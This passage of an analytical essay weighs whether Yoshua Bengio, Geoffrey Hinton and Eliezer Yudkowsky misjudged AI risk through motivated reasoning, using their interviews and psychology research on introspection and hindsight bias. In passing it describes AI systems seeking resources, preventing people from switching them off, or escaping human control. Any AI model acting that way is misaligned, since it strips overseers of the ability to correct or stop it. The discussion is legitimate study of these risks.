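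Until about 2002, he believed that any superintelligence would do what is right of its own accord. If moral truths exist, he reasoned, a mind much cleverer than ours would discover them and feel bound by them. If they don't exist, nothing matters and nothing would be lost. He later saw that he had assumed, without showing it, that a moral truth must be able to motivate every possible mind. A machine might understand human morality perfectly and have no inclination to follow it.

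Yudkowsky's mistaken belief that a perfectly rational being would be moral does not look motivated on its own, since philosophers with no plans to build one have held it too. He blames it partly on simple confusion about what morality is, and partly on admiring intelligence so much that he credited it with every other virtue.

The way he gave up the belief is more telling. He first allowed that there might be no moral truth that binds every mind, and began to think about giving a superintelligence a morality as a precaution. Then he took that possibility more seriously. Each time he conceded a point, he still intended to build superintelligence, but he repaired the plan and found a new justification for it without admitting that he had been wrong.

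People with nothing at stake usually become less sure of a belief when their reason for it fails. Someone who keeps the conclusion and looks for another reason probably never depended on the first one. The no-stake test can therefore use what a person did when their main argument failed, without anyone having to imagine a different life for them. Yudkowsky does badly on this version of the test, at least as he tells the story. He was writing some six years later, for readers he wanted to teach to give in to good evidence quickly, so he may have made the story neater than the events were.

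### Bengio's account, claim by claim

Bengio describes more than one kind of failure in his statements about himself. Most of the statements below come from his 2023 essay, and the last comes from what he said and wrote in 2026.

| What Bengio says about his past | What it most resembles | Would he have thought the same with nothing at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI was decades to centuries away | An honest but wrong forecast | Probably, given how unimpressive the systems were |
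| Society would gain large benefits well before any danger | A consequence of the forecast, perhaps with some help from a wish | Unclear, since early benefits do not prevent later harm |
| Nobody could yet design safeguards for unknown systems | An honest judgement about research | Probably, though it was also a reason for worry |
| It never crossed his mind that some knowledge could be dangerous | Never asking | Unclear, for the same reason as with Feynman |
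| He understood Russell's argument but had not digested it | Agreeing without acting | Probably, as far as the belief goes |
| Most of the field held the same views | Following colleagues | Yes, if he took their agreement as evidence |
| He made little of warnings because he wanted to feel good about his work | Motivated reasoning | No, by his own account |

Several rows need qualifying. The question that never crossed his mind was about dangerous knowledge; he had thought about losing control of AI at least since reading Russell. He says that many colleagues still hold his old views, but not that he held them because they did. As a founder of the field, he probably influenced its opinion more than it influenced his, although it is easier to hold a view that nobody around you questions.

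Bengio's judgement about safeguards shows how a sincere reason can also support what a person wants to do. He thought safety work should wait because nobody knew how future systems would work. Someone else could have concluded from the same premise that nobody had grounds to expect such systems to be controllable, and that the field should be careful about building them. Bengio's conclusion let him carry on with his work, but many others reached it too, and it was the more usual way to think about a research problem, so his choice is weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

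Bengio may have dismissed the risk without any motive to do so, because he expected it to be far off. People with no stake in AI do little about dangers they expect in a hundred years, and with the same forecast they would probably have left this one to specialists or the next generation, as he did.

Scientific habit pushes in the same direction. Bengio tells a story about the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. By Szilard's account, both wanted to be conservative. Fermi, who put the chance at about 10 percent, thought this meant playing it down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution. Following Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, Bengio says that being cautious in making a scientific claim differs from being cautious in deciding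 what to do.

Bengio does not apply the story to his own past, but it fits. A scientist who will not assert what the evidence cannot support may treat a possible catastrophe as unproven and go back to work, even without wanting to believe there is no danger. The forecast was enough to explain Bengio's dismissal of the risk, but dismissing it was still a mistake, since an unproven danger may deserve precautions.

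A wish may still have shaped the forecast itself, leading a researcher to predict a distant date and then dismiss the risk because of that date. Bengio's remark that he had been hiding behind the belief that dangerous AI was far off suggests this order. Comparing him with his colleagues makes this hard to check, since most of them gave similar dates and had similar reasons to like them. Forecasters with no career in AI to protect would make a better comparison.

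One reason to doubt that wishful thinking strongly affected when Bengio expected human-level AI is that his wishes conflicted. He wanted his work to be harmless, which gave him cause to hope that human-level AI was far away. But he had also spent years trying to give neural networks the ability to reason, and people who work towards a goal usually hope to reach it. He expected both success and danger to be a long way off, whereas a researcher who simply believed whatever was most pleasant might have expected success within his own career and no danger at all.

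Bengio's response when his forecast failed is also some evidence that his lack of worry had depended on it. The forecast had been his main reason for not worrying, and he lost that reason in early 2023. Unworried colleagues such as LeCun still had other reasons to offer, but Bengio did not adopt any of them, even though he was hoping for reassurance. Unlike Yudkowsky, he did not keep his old conclusion and find new support for it.

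Kunda's account, however, also predicts that people give up a comfortable belief once they can no longer justify it, and by 2023 the justification had become much weaker. Bengio's motives had changed too, since he now had a grandson whose future worried him. Both an honest forecaster who met surprising evidence and a motivated reasoner who could no longer justify his belief could have changed their minds that winter. The speed of the change makes it slightly more likely that Bengio was an honest forecaster.

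Bengio's forecast of "decades to centuries" explains his response to the people who tried to warn him least well. Anyone who gives so wide a range is admitting that they do not know. Someone that uncertain, with nothing to lose, would have had good reason to ask a worried student such as David Krueger what he had read, and whether the first danger might come early in the range. Bengio says that he paid little attention to such arguments and made light of them. He may only have been busy, but he was applying a looser standard to the view that let him continue than to the view that might have stopped him, as people did with the strip of paper. His own explanation, motivated reasoning, is the most plausible one here.

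## What Hinton regrets and what he does not

Hinton changed his mind in the same months as Bengio, and journalists often report their regrets together, but Hinton explains his past views differently. He says he expected superintelligence to come much later and wishes he had thought about it sooner, but that given what he knew then, he would do the same research again.

### His statements from 2023 to 2026

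Hinton's best-known statement of regret is a journalist's paraphrase. In its interview of 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* reported that a part of him now regretted his life's work. It then quoted him as saying "I console myself with the normal excuse", which was that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Prakash retold the interview the same day under a headline that said Hinton regrets his life's work, without the qualification that a part of him does.

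Six months later Hinton seemed to deny any regret. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, writes that people often ask Hinton whether he regrets his work, and that he doesn't. He had recently answered one journalist with a link to Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien". Hinton enjoys sending one-line email replies, so the song may have been mostly a joke, but he also gave Rothman reasons. When he began, nobody thought the technology would succeed, and even when it started to, nobody thought it would succeed so quickly.

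In October 2024, when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics, a journalist asked him about the *New York Times* article. According to Scienceline, he distinguished between guilty regret, which people feel when they did something they knew they shouldn't do, and hindsight regret, which they feel about something they would do again in the same circumstances, although it may turn out badly. "That second kind of regret, I have," he said.

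When Hinton was in Stockholm that December to collect the prize, he again denied feeling guilty regret but said, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier" (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024). He explained why he hadn't in an interview recorded the day before (The Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). He had always thought that superintelligence was a long way off and that "we could worry about it later", while the task for now was to make machines more intelligent. He pointed out that Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them. Hinton said most people don't think about that problem until it gets close.

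In a June 2025 podcast, Hinton said it was "always very obvious" that people would misuse AI, for example to make autonomous weapons (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said he had been slower to see that AI might become smarter than people and make them irrelevant, which others had recognised 20 years before. Asked how he could have failed to foresee this, he answered that neural networks were once so much worse than people at vision and language that the worry seemed silly.

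Hinton gave his fullest statement in December 2025, in an interview by Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that while helping to develop AI, he had thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". He regretted "a bit" that AI was coming faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to work out how to coexist with it. He also said that without him progress might have been a week or two slower.

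A news story about the same interview makes him sound surer that he isn't guilty than the transcript does. Sun (2025), in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, quotes him as saying that he wasn't very aware of the risks "and so I don't feel guilty". In the transcript, he breaks off after "I don't feel" and starts a new sentence. Later he says only that he doesn't feel "that guilty", because other people would have done the work.

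In 2026 he has sounded sadder about the outcome. Stellar Moments' *We Created Beings More Intelligent Than Us, and We're Not Ready* (2026), an unofficial summary of a January BBC interview, quotes him as "very sad" about what AI has become. In November he told the *Guardian* that people might have been "better off never developing it", and TechRadar took its headline, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, from that remark.

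That remark is less of a change than it may seem, because three years earlier he had told Rothman that it was not unreasonable to think people would be better off without AI, just as they might have been without fossil fuels. The remark is also a judgement about how things turned out, and someone can wish that nobody had invented a technology while still believing that its inventors acted reasonably.

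### What he said in 2015

Hinton was already talking about the dangers of AI eight years before he left Google. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Nick Bostrom, ends with a meeting at the Royal Society in London where Hinton gave the keynote. Afterwards the reporter heard Hinton tell Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was in the camp that considered it hopeless. Bostrom asked if he meant AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people.

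Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark reminded the reporter of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Hinton was probably alluding to this deliberately. According to the *New York Times* in 2023, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but he had since stopped.

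This is hard to reconcile with his statement to Zhao ten years later that he wasn't very aware of the risks. He expected governments to use the technology to terrorise people, so he knew of a serious risk, and he does not sound as if he thought it would be mainly good. He may have been thinking of his early career when he spoke to Zhao, since he began working on neural networks in 1972, but his statement cannot be true of misuse in 2015. His June 2025 account, that misuse was always obvious and that he was slow to recognise the danger from superintelligence, fits the record much better.

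He knew more than "slow" suggests, even about superintelligence. When the reporter then asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of biology, but that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton still uses this argument with the same example, as he did in Stockholm in 2024. In 2025 he told Zhao that developers should try to build superintelligent AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. So in 2015 he already had one of the main arguments that now alarm him, but he thought it would not matter for at least 55 years.

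Hinton's forecast that success was far off seems to have been sincere. Rothman writes that Hinton used to think of his research as part of a project that might succeed a century later, after his death. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) doubts that even Hinton understood at the time how powerful his approach could become.

Hinton attributes his change of mind to what he calls a "eureka month or two". ChatGPT had come out, and he had seen Google's PaLM language model explain why a joke was funny, which he had always treated as a test of real understanding. He had also realised how much better digital machines are than brains at sharing what they learn. All of this was evidence that AI was more capable than he had thought.

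His remark that he was in the hopeless camp is more ambiguous. Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained that some people think controlling AI is hopeless and others think it will be easy, and that both groups conclude they needn't make any effort now. Hinton may have been borrowing Bostrom's terms. Believing that control is hopeless is unpleasant, but it can be convenient for someone who wants to carry on with his research. If a wish influenced what Hinton believed in 2015, it may have influenced this belief. However, the reason he gave for continuing was the prospect of discovery, not hopelessness.

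### Culpable ignorance

Hinton distinguishes guilty regret, which is for people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, from hindsight regret, which is for people who acted reasonably on what they knew. His distinction leaves out culpable ignorance, or not knowing something one should have found out.

The philosopher Holly Smith analysed such cases in her 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance*. In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it a high concentration of oxygen. A recent issue of his medical journal had warned of this danger, but he hadn't read it. His first wrong is failing to inform himself, which Smith called the "benighting act", and his second is unknowingly harming the baby. She asked whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal.

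The doctor could truthfully say what Hinton says, because with the same knowledge he would give the same treatment again. Anyone who acted on what they believed could say the same, even if they should have known better. Hinton's statement therefore rules out guilty regret, but it doesn't show that his ignorance was innocent. That depends on whether he had missed an earlier chance to learn about the danger, and how much reason he had to take it.

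For most of his career, Hinton had little reason to worry about catastrophic risk. He told Rothman that in the 1980s, neural networks couldn't do anything better than a child could. When he saw *The Terminator*, in which a neural network sets out to destroy humanity, he was pleased that the film made the technology look promising. Few people would blame him for this. Scientists can't investigate every danger that films associate with their field, and nothing in Turing's warning suggested that the problem was close.

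Hinton's dismissal of the risk is harder to excuse after 2012. That year he and two students built a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. The field then advanced much faster than he had expected, which gave him reason to doubt his forecasts. By 2015 he also doubted that people could control something smarter than themselves, and he was talking to Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on the subject.

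His forecast of "no sooner than 2070" was also unusually confident, because it ruled out dates that many of his peers took seriously. The most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2050. The comparison is rough, because Hinton was chatting after a conference and did not define what he meant by AI.

In Hinton's defence, reading Bostrom might not have changed much. His most important mistake was about timing, and no book could have told him when human-level AI would arrive. Bengio read Russell's book in 2019 and carried on as before. But Bostrom feared that it would take longer to learn to control superintelligence than to build it. If Bostrom was right, a date of 2070 was a poor reason to wait, because researchers needed to start early.

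So Hinton's ignorance was probably innocent at first and became at least partly culpable in the ten years before he changed his mind. He comes close to admitting this when he says he wishes he had thought about safety earlier. His wish is more than hindsight regret, because he could have started in 2015 by following up a doubt he had just expressed to a reporter.

Hinton can still stand by his research without contradicting himself. The more lenient answer to Smith's question is that someone in his position is to blame for failing to look into the danger, but not for what he built in the meantime. Hinton has said he wishes he had thought about the problem sooner, but he has not said that his failure to look was wrong.

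People can be culpably ignorant without motivated reasoning. Smith's doctor might have been lazy, or absorbed in other work. Bengio says he paid too little attention because he wanted to feel good about what he was doing, whereas Hinton says the danger seemed distant and he was concentrating on making machines more intelligent. Hinton also told his Nobel interviewer that he is "very good at ignoring what other people say". This helped him persist when almost everyone in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, but it may also have made warnings easier to ignore.

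### If he hadn't done it, somebody else would have

Hinton's "normal excuse", that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, is true only if they would have done it at about the same time. His own estimate of a week or two's delay is hard to believe. He told Zhao that perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on such ideas 20 or 40 years ago. He said on the podcast that the best students who believed in neural networks came to him because so few good universities had groups in the field. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI.

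Hinton also thinks that a few individuals can make a large difference. He believes neural networks would have been accepted much sooner if Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann had not died young. If their deaths delayed the field by years, it would be odd for his own absence to have delayed it by only two weeks.

But without Hinton, someone else would probably have shown what large neural networks could do, perhaps months or a few years later. According to the New Yorker, deep learning took off after 2010 because researchers had much more data and cheap, powerful processors made for video games, and it needed no profound theoretical breakthrough.

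If so, he could not have prevented today's AI by refusing to work on it, which removes the most obvious reason for refusing but doesn't make taking part right. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells poison to a murderer is still to blame even if the shop next door sells it too. Each of the hundred or so researchers could also use the same excuse, and although perhaps none of them was indispensable, they developed the technology together.

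A delay could also have been valuable in itself. Hinton most regrets that people may not have enough time to learn how to coexist with superintelligence. An extra week or two would hardly help, but a few years might. The more his work sped up AI, the less time it left for that learning.

The excuse that someone else would have made his discoveries also doesn't cover his failure to think about safety. Few people could have given a warning in 2015 that carried as much weight as his. And if he was so easy to replace as a researcher, the field would have lost little if he had turned to safety then.

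Hinton called this argument the normal excuse and said he consoled himself with it. Calling an argument an excuse usually implies that there is something to excuse, and his wording showed that he knew how readily people use this one whether or not it is true. He was taking comfort in a reassuring argument, as Bengio says people do, but he knew he was doing so. The comfort concerned only his own past and didn't make him think that AI was safe. By December 2025 he no longer called the argument an excuse and gave it as a reason for not feeling very guilty.

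### Why his case differs from Bengio's

Bengio says that a wish affected what he believed. Hinton expected governments to abuse AI and said so openly, but he kept working on it. When he said in 2015 that discovery was too sweet, he was explaining why he carried on despite that belief.

Hinton talks freely about other interests he had at stake. He says he joined Google at 65 because he needed several million dollars to make sure that a son with learning difficulties would never be homeless. He also says that people who work for a big company censor themselves because it feels wrong to damage it. That affects what people say in public, but he has not said that money or loyalty changed what he thought.

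Rothman reports that Hinton suspects scepticism about AI's potential is often motivated by an unjustified faith that humans are special. Hinton does not give a similar explanation of his own past views.

Hinton sounds most like Bengio when he talks about the present. On the podcast he said that he can see the threat intellectually but has not come to terms with it emotionally, and that he doesn't like to think about what could happen to his children. Bengio describes his reaction to Russell's book in 2019 in nearly the same way. But Hinton's reluctance has not stopped him from believing in the danger, and he spends his time warning people about it.

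Two of the three Turing laureates, Bengio and Hinton, changed their minds about the risk, but only Bengio says that a motive kept him from seeing it. Only he says he feels guilt, according to Fortune. Hinton mainly describes a wrong forecast, a question he put off and the attraction of discovery, so his regret should not count as an admission of motivated reasoning.

If anything, Hinton's account makes Bengio's slightly less certain, because Hinton made a similar mistake and does not mention wanting to feel good about his work when he explains it. But people seldom notice their own motivated reasoning, so Hinton might give the same account even if such a desire had helped persuade him that AI would not arrive before 2070.

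## How well people can tell why they held a belief

Neither Hinton's silence about motives nor Bengio's confession proves much. Bengio can remember what he thought in 2019 and how he felt about his work. But when he says the feeling caused the thought, he is explaining his own judgement, and people often do that wrongly. Psychologists have tested this mostly by secretly arranging the cause of a person's judgement and then asking them why they made it.

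### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a consumer survey they staged in a shop. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

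Nisbett and Wilson admitted that people might deny such an influence just to avoid looking silly. That explanation is less likely for an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. Most then solved the problem within 45 seconds by making a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew from other trials to be no help. All of these people said that the twirled weight had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

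Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor. They varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect the ratings.

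The women's reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the five facts on their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. For ratings of how much the women liked her, their reports correlated −0.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Both groups were right where common sense was right, and the women had no advantage in explaining their own judgements.

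Other psychologists objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-application study found signs that the women had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted what would have an effect no better than their subjects did. They did not claim that people can never report such causes accurately. Someone might do better if a researcher interrupted them in the middle of a judgement, or coached them to observe their own thoughts.

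Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, defend first-person reports along similar lines. They accept that a report may be flawed as a complete and objective description of what happened in someone's mind, but think the dispute depends largely on what one expects introspection to provide. Even if coaching helps, it would help most soon after the judgement, and Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave unreliable reports after only a few minutes or seconds. An interviewer coaching Bengio today would be relying on his memories of 2019, which he has since had strong reasons to reinterpret.

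Most people, told that a leading AI scientist had played down warnings about AI, would guess, as Bengio does, that he did not want to think badly of his work. Bengio introduced the idea to a journalist as something psychologists have a name for. The guess may well be right, since the experiments with threats of electric shocks and lost money suggest that unwelcome possibilities bias judgement. But because an outsider would guess the same thing, Bengio's own account adds less evidence than it seems to.

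Bengio knows some things about himself that an outsider does not. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. The man may simply have assumed that this is why people enjoy parties, then checked that his six worst enemies had not come. Bengio can make a similar check. He knows that he loved his research, that he had heard the warnings, and that in 2023 he hoped someone would reassure him. His explanation would fail if he had been indifferent to his work or had never heard the warnings. It passes those checks, but it would also pass them if he had loved his research and still forecast the risk honestly.

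### Seeing bias in oneself and in others

People readily blame bias when they explain what others think. In a survey reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), 24 Stanford students rated how strongly they showed eight common biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. The gap was smaller when another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other people there.

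In a follow-up study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 conceded that an objective measure would rate them lower than they had rated themselves. Most of the rest thought their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

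By this standard Bengio's confession is unusual. Most of those students denied a bias they had just shown, even though they had a description of it in front of them and were invited to admit it. But they were judging their present selves, while Bengio is judging a past self whose opinion he no longer shares. Pronin and colleagues argue that people tend to attribute disagreement to the other person's bias. People who change their minds may see their former selves in much the same way. Pronin and colleagues did not test this, but it would make a past bias easier to confess than a present one. Bengio does say that biases probably still affect his thinking, but he has not named a current belief that he suspects he holds partly because he wants to.

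The students said they were at least as likely as their classmates to put things off and to underestimate how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues think this is because such failings become obvious afterwards, when the deadline has passed and the work is not done. ChatGPT made the error in Bengio's forecast just as obvious, so it is not surprising that he admits it. But ChatGPT could not show him why he had made the forecast.

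Pronin (2007) adds that people rely heavily on introspection to judge whether they are biased, although bias mostly goes unnoticed. Someone can look inward, find no bias and honestly report that there was none. Confessions are also open to error, because if the influence on Bengio was unconscious, as he says, he did not observe it at the time and must have inferred it later.

His 2026 claim that people do not even let certain thoughts arise is more doubtful than his general point. Wilson and Dunn write in *Self-Knowledge* that psychologists disagree about whether people succeed in shutting out unwanted thoughts and feelings. They think a more common problem is that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness. People can therefore be unaware of their motives without having hidden them from themselves.

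### Remembering what seemed likely

ChatGPT had already overturned Bengio's forecast when he first suggested that he had looked the other way. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome changes what people think they could have foreseen, in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). People read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

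In a study by Fischhoff, people who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. He made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one people gave an outcome a higher chance if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When he asked other people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the difference was still 9.2 points. The effect was greatest for outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand.

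Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it has since appeared in more than 800 scholarly papers, according to *Hindsight Bias* (2012). Replications of the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 people and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. The general effect is probably real, but that doesn't mean it distorts every memory.

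Hindsight bias does not seem to have distorted Bengio's memory of his own forecast. In a study by Fischhoff, people made predictions before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher chance than they actually had. Bengio's interviews from the time, however, match the distant forecast he remembers.

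Hindsight could more easily have changed how he remembers the warnings. Fischhoff also asked his readers how relevant each fact in the account was, including the fact that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Readers thought this fact was important if they believed the British had won, but not if they believed the Gurkhas had. Readers he told to ignore the ending showed the same pattern, so they believed they would have judged the fact the same way without knowing what happened.

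Bengio must find Russell's book and the arguments of David Krueger, the student who tried to interest him in the risk, more convincing now than he did in 2019. Once a warning seems obviously important, it is hard to understand how an intelligent person could have set it aside, and a hidden motive is a natural explanation. But if the warning was less compelling at the time, an honest misjudgement may be enough to explain the dismissal. Hindsight bias can therefore make motivated reasoning seem like a necessary explanation when it is not. Fischhoff describes a decision maker who looks back on a surprise, finds that it now seems to have been likely, and can only berate himself for not having acted.

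### Scientists who stop believing their own findings

In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 scientists, and 44 percent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. The loss of confidence was on public record in only 17 percent of these cases. The survey went out mainly through psychology groups and mailing lists, so the figures may not hold for scientists in general.

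Among those who had kept quiet, about two thirds said they were not sure enough of their doubts, and nearly half thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need correcting. A third did not want to hurt their co-authors' feelings, and a quarter worried about how others would see it. Silence is evidently normal among scientists who have changed their minds, so public confessions like Bengio's are a small and probably unusual sample.

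About half of those who had lost confidence blamed research practices they now considered questionable, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. Rohrer and colleagues also published 13 signed statements by psychologists, some of whom came close to confessing motivated reasoning. In one, Christopher Chabris wrote that when he and his co-author studied how chess masters recognise positions, they tried different rules for leaving out unusual trials and picked an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis.

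Richard Lucas excluded participants who seemed to have misunderstood his instructions. He still finds that reason convincing, but he admits that nobody would have looked for misunderstandings if he and his co-author had got the results they wanted. Psychologists find the same pattern in experiments on motivated reasoning.

Chabris and Lucas are good witnesses because they can report what they did without having to identify their motives by introspection. They remember which analyses they ran and when they went back to check the data, and other people can often confirm this from the files. Bengio has offered few details of this kind. He says that he gave little weight to his colleagues' arguments, but he does not say which ones, what fault he found with them, or whether he would have found the same fault in a reassuring argument.

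### What Bengio said before 2023

Some of Bengio's account can be compared with older sources. In January 2016, MIT Technology Review published an interview with him, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Bengio, 2016). The magazine's introduction claimed that people who fear dangerously intelligent machines misunderstand the state of computer science. Those are the magazine's words, but they fit the view Bengio remembers holding. Om Malik (2016), a writer and investor, recommended the interview to his readers. He summarized its answer as "not anytime soon" and welcomed some sanity after the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

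Bengio now says that he paid little attention to such arguments, but a comment in an online discussion of the interview *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* fits that recollection less well. A doctoral student in his laboratory, apparently Krueger, wrote at around that time that he had spoken with Bengio about the issue several times and that "he has moved on this issue". Judging by the replies, the student, who was trying to persuade Bengio, meant that Bengio had become more concerned.

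In January 2017 Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI that produced the Asilomar Principles, guidelines for AI research, some of which deal with catastrophic risk. When Conn (2017) asked him for the highlights in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, he chose the first day's talks by economists, especially Jeffrey Sachs's, and praised the data on automation. This fits his memory of caring mostly about the nearer effects of AI on society. It is only weak evidence that he was avoiding the topic of catastrophic risk, since the talks may simply have been good.

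The following year he told Knight (2018), in *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*, that he disliked the idea of an AI race between countries. He thought people should consider both how to build smarter machines and how to spread the benefits of AI widely. He was again worried about how people would use AI, and saw no conflict between making it safe for society and making it more intelligent.

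In 2019, the year he read Russell's book, Bengio took part in a public debate about its central concern. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange, which began when LeCun posted a short opinion piece telling people not to fear the Terminator. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as gaining resources or preventing people from switching them off. The person who reproduced the exchange praised Bengio for facilitating it well. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, another reader often agreed with Russell and Bengio but granted that LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador sometimes made good points.

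Bengio is right that he expected dangerous AI to be far off and that he knew about the risk of losing control. But he was less evasive than his recent statements suggest. He discussed the risk repeatedly with a student and helped run a debate about it. Someone who could not let himself think about it would hardly have done either. His conduct fits his 2023 essay better than it fits those statements. It also weakens what had looked like the best evidence of motivated reasoning, his neglect of the people who tried to warn him.

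Knight's interview also mentions that in 2016 Bengio co-founded Element AI, a company that helped large firms find commercial uses for AI research. Founders normally own part of their company, so he probably had money at stake as well as self-respect, which complicates his claim that money was not the reason. He may still be right that it made no difference to him. But Nisbett and Wilson's results give little reason to think he could tell which of the two motives had influenced him, and he has named the more sympathetic one.

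### Why "I looked away" may be easier to accept than "I judged badly"

Bengio's confession can seem credible because it is unflattering. He says he fooled himself on a matter of life and death, and few people would invent that to improve their reputation. Nearly everyone in his field had made the same forecast, and he could have given only that more comfortable explanation, as Hinton more or less does.

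For a scientist, admitting to motivated reasoning can be less unflattering than admitting to poor judgement. Bengio's standing depends on his ability to judge evidence about AI. If he simply misjudged it for decades, people may wonder why they should trust his new forecast. If his judgement was sound but a wish got in the way, it should work properly now that he has faced the wish. The second explanation makes him look somewhat worse morally but protects his reputation as an expert. It also makes the failure one that could happen to anybody.

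Blaming motivated reasoning is also somewhat flattering. Fischhoff notes that people like to believe they "would have known all along" what they could only have learned from the outcome. A researcher who says "I looked away" implies that he had seen something to look away from. He is partly claiming to have foreseen the danger, which he would not be doing if he said he never expected it.

Bengio may still be right about his motives. People can take comfort in a true explanation, and he seems to have suffered over this one. He had also hinted at it in 2023, before he had much of a public role as a critic of the AI companies. But he gains some comfort from the confession, so it deserves less trust than one made purely against his own interest.

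His growing certainty also deserves some caution, since he has cited no new fact about what he did or thought in 2019. He may have become more candid as the subject grew less painful, and people do not always see their own bias at first, as with the students who denied theirs a minute after showing it. But by 2026 he had also told the story many times to audiences he wanted to persuade. His 2023 essay is the better guide to what he believed, because it is closer to the events and includes reasons that do not fit a simple moral. His testimony about why he believed it is only modest evidence of motivated reasoning.

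### What documents or witnesses could settle

Bengio evaluated Russell's book before publication, so he may have written an assessment that would be better evidence. If he accepted the argument and objected only that the danger was distant, that would support the view that he was making an honest forecast. If he searched hard for faults in the argument while accepting weaker arguments for optimism elsewhere, that would support his own diagnosis of motivated reasoning.

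Comparing Bengio's forecasts to different audiences would be a more revealing test. Researchers like to tell funders and investors that success is near, and to tell worried people that it is far away. If Bengio predicted human-like reasoning much sooner in his grant applications, or his presentations for Element AI, than he did to people who asked about the danger, his forecasts varied with what he wanted them to achieve. Applicants sometimes exaggerate without believing what they write, so his private letters to collaborators would be even better evidence.

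Krueger could describe their conversations. The most important detail would be how Bengio responded when Krueger answered one of his objections. If Bengio raised a new objection each time and went on as before, much as Yudkowsky kept finding new justifications, that would suggest a motive. The comment that Bengio had "moved" suggests otherwise. Krueger could also say whether Bengio ever asked him what to read.

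The best evidence would be something Bengio wrote in the winter of 2022–23, while he was changing his mind and before he had explained the change to anyone. A message to a friend admitting that he had been avoiding the subject for years would be much stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than anything he could say now. If he wrote only about GPT-4's reasoning and the date of human-level AI, that would favour the simpler explanation that he had made a bad forecast and then corrected it.

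## Do the confessions count against researchers who are unworried today?

Bengio told Wiblin that wanting to feel good about one's work affects many people's thinking, though not always. If so, his confession may be a reason to put less trust in colleagues who still see no danger. He has not set this out as a formal argument, but it would need five steps:

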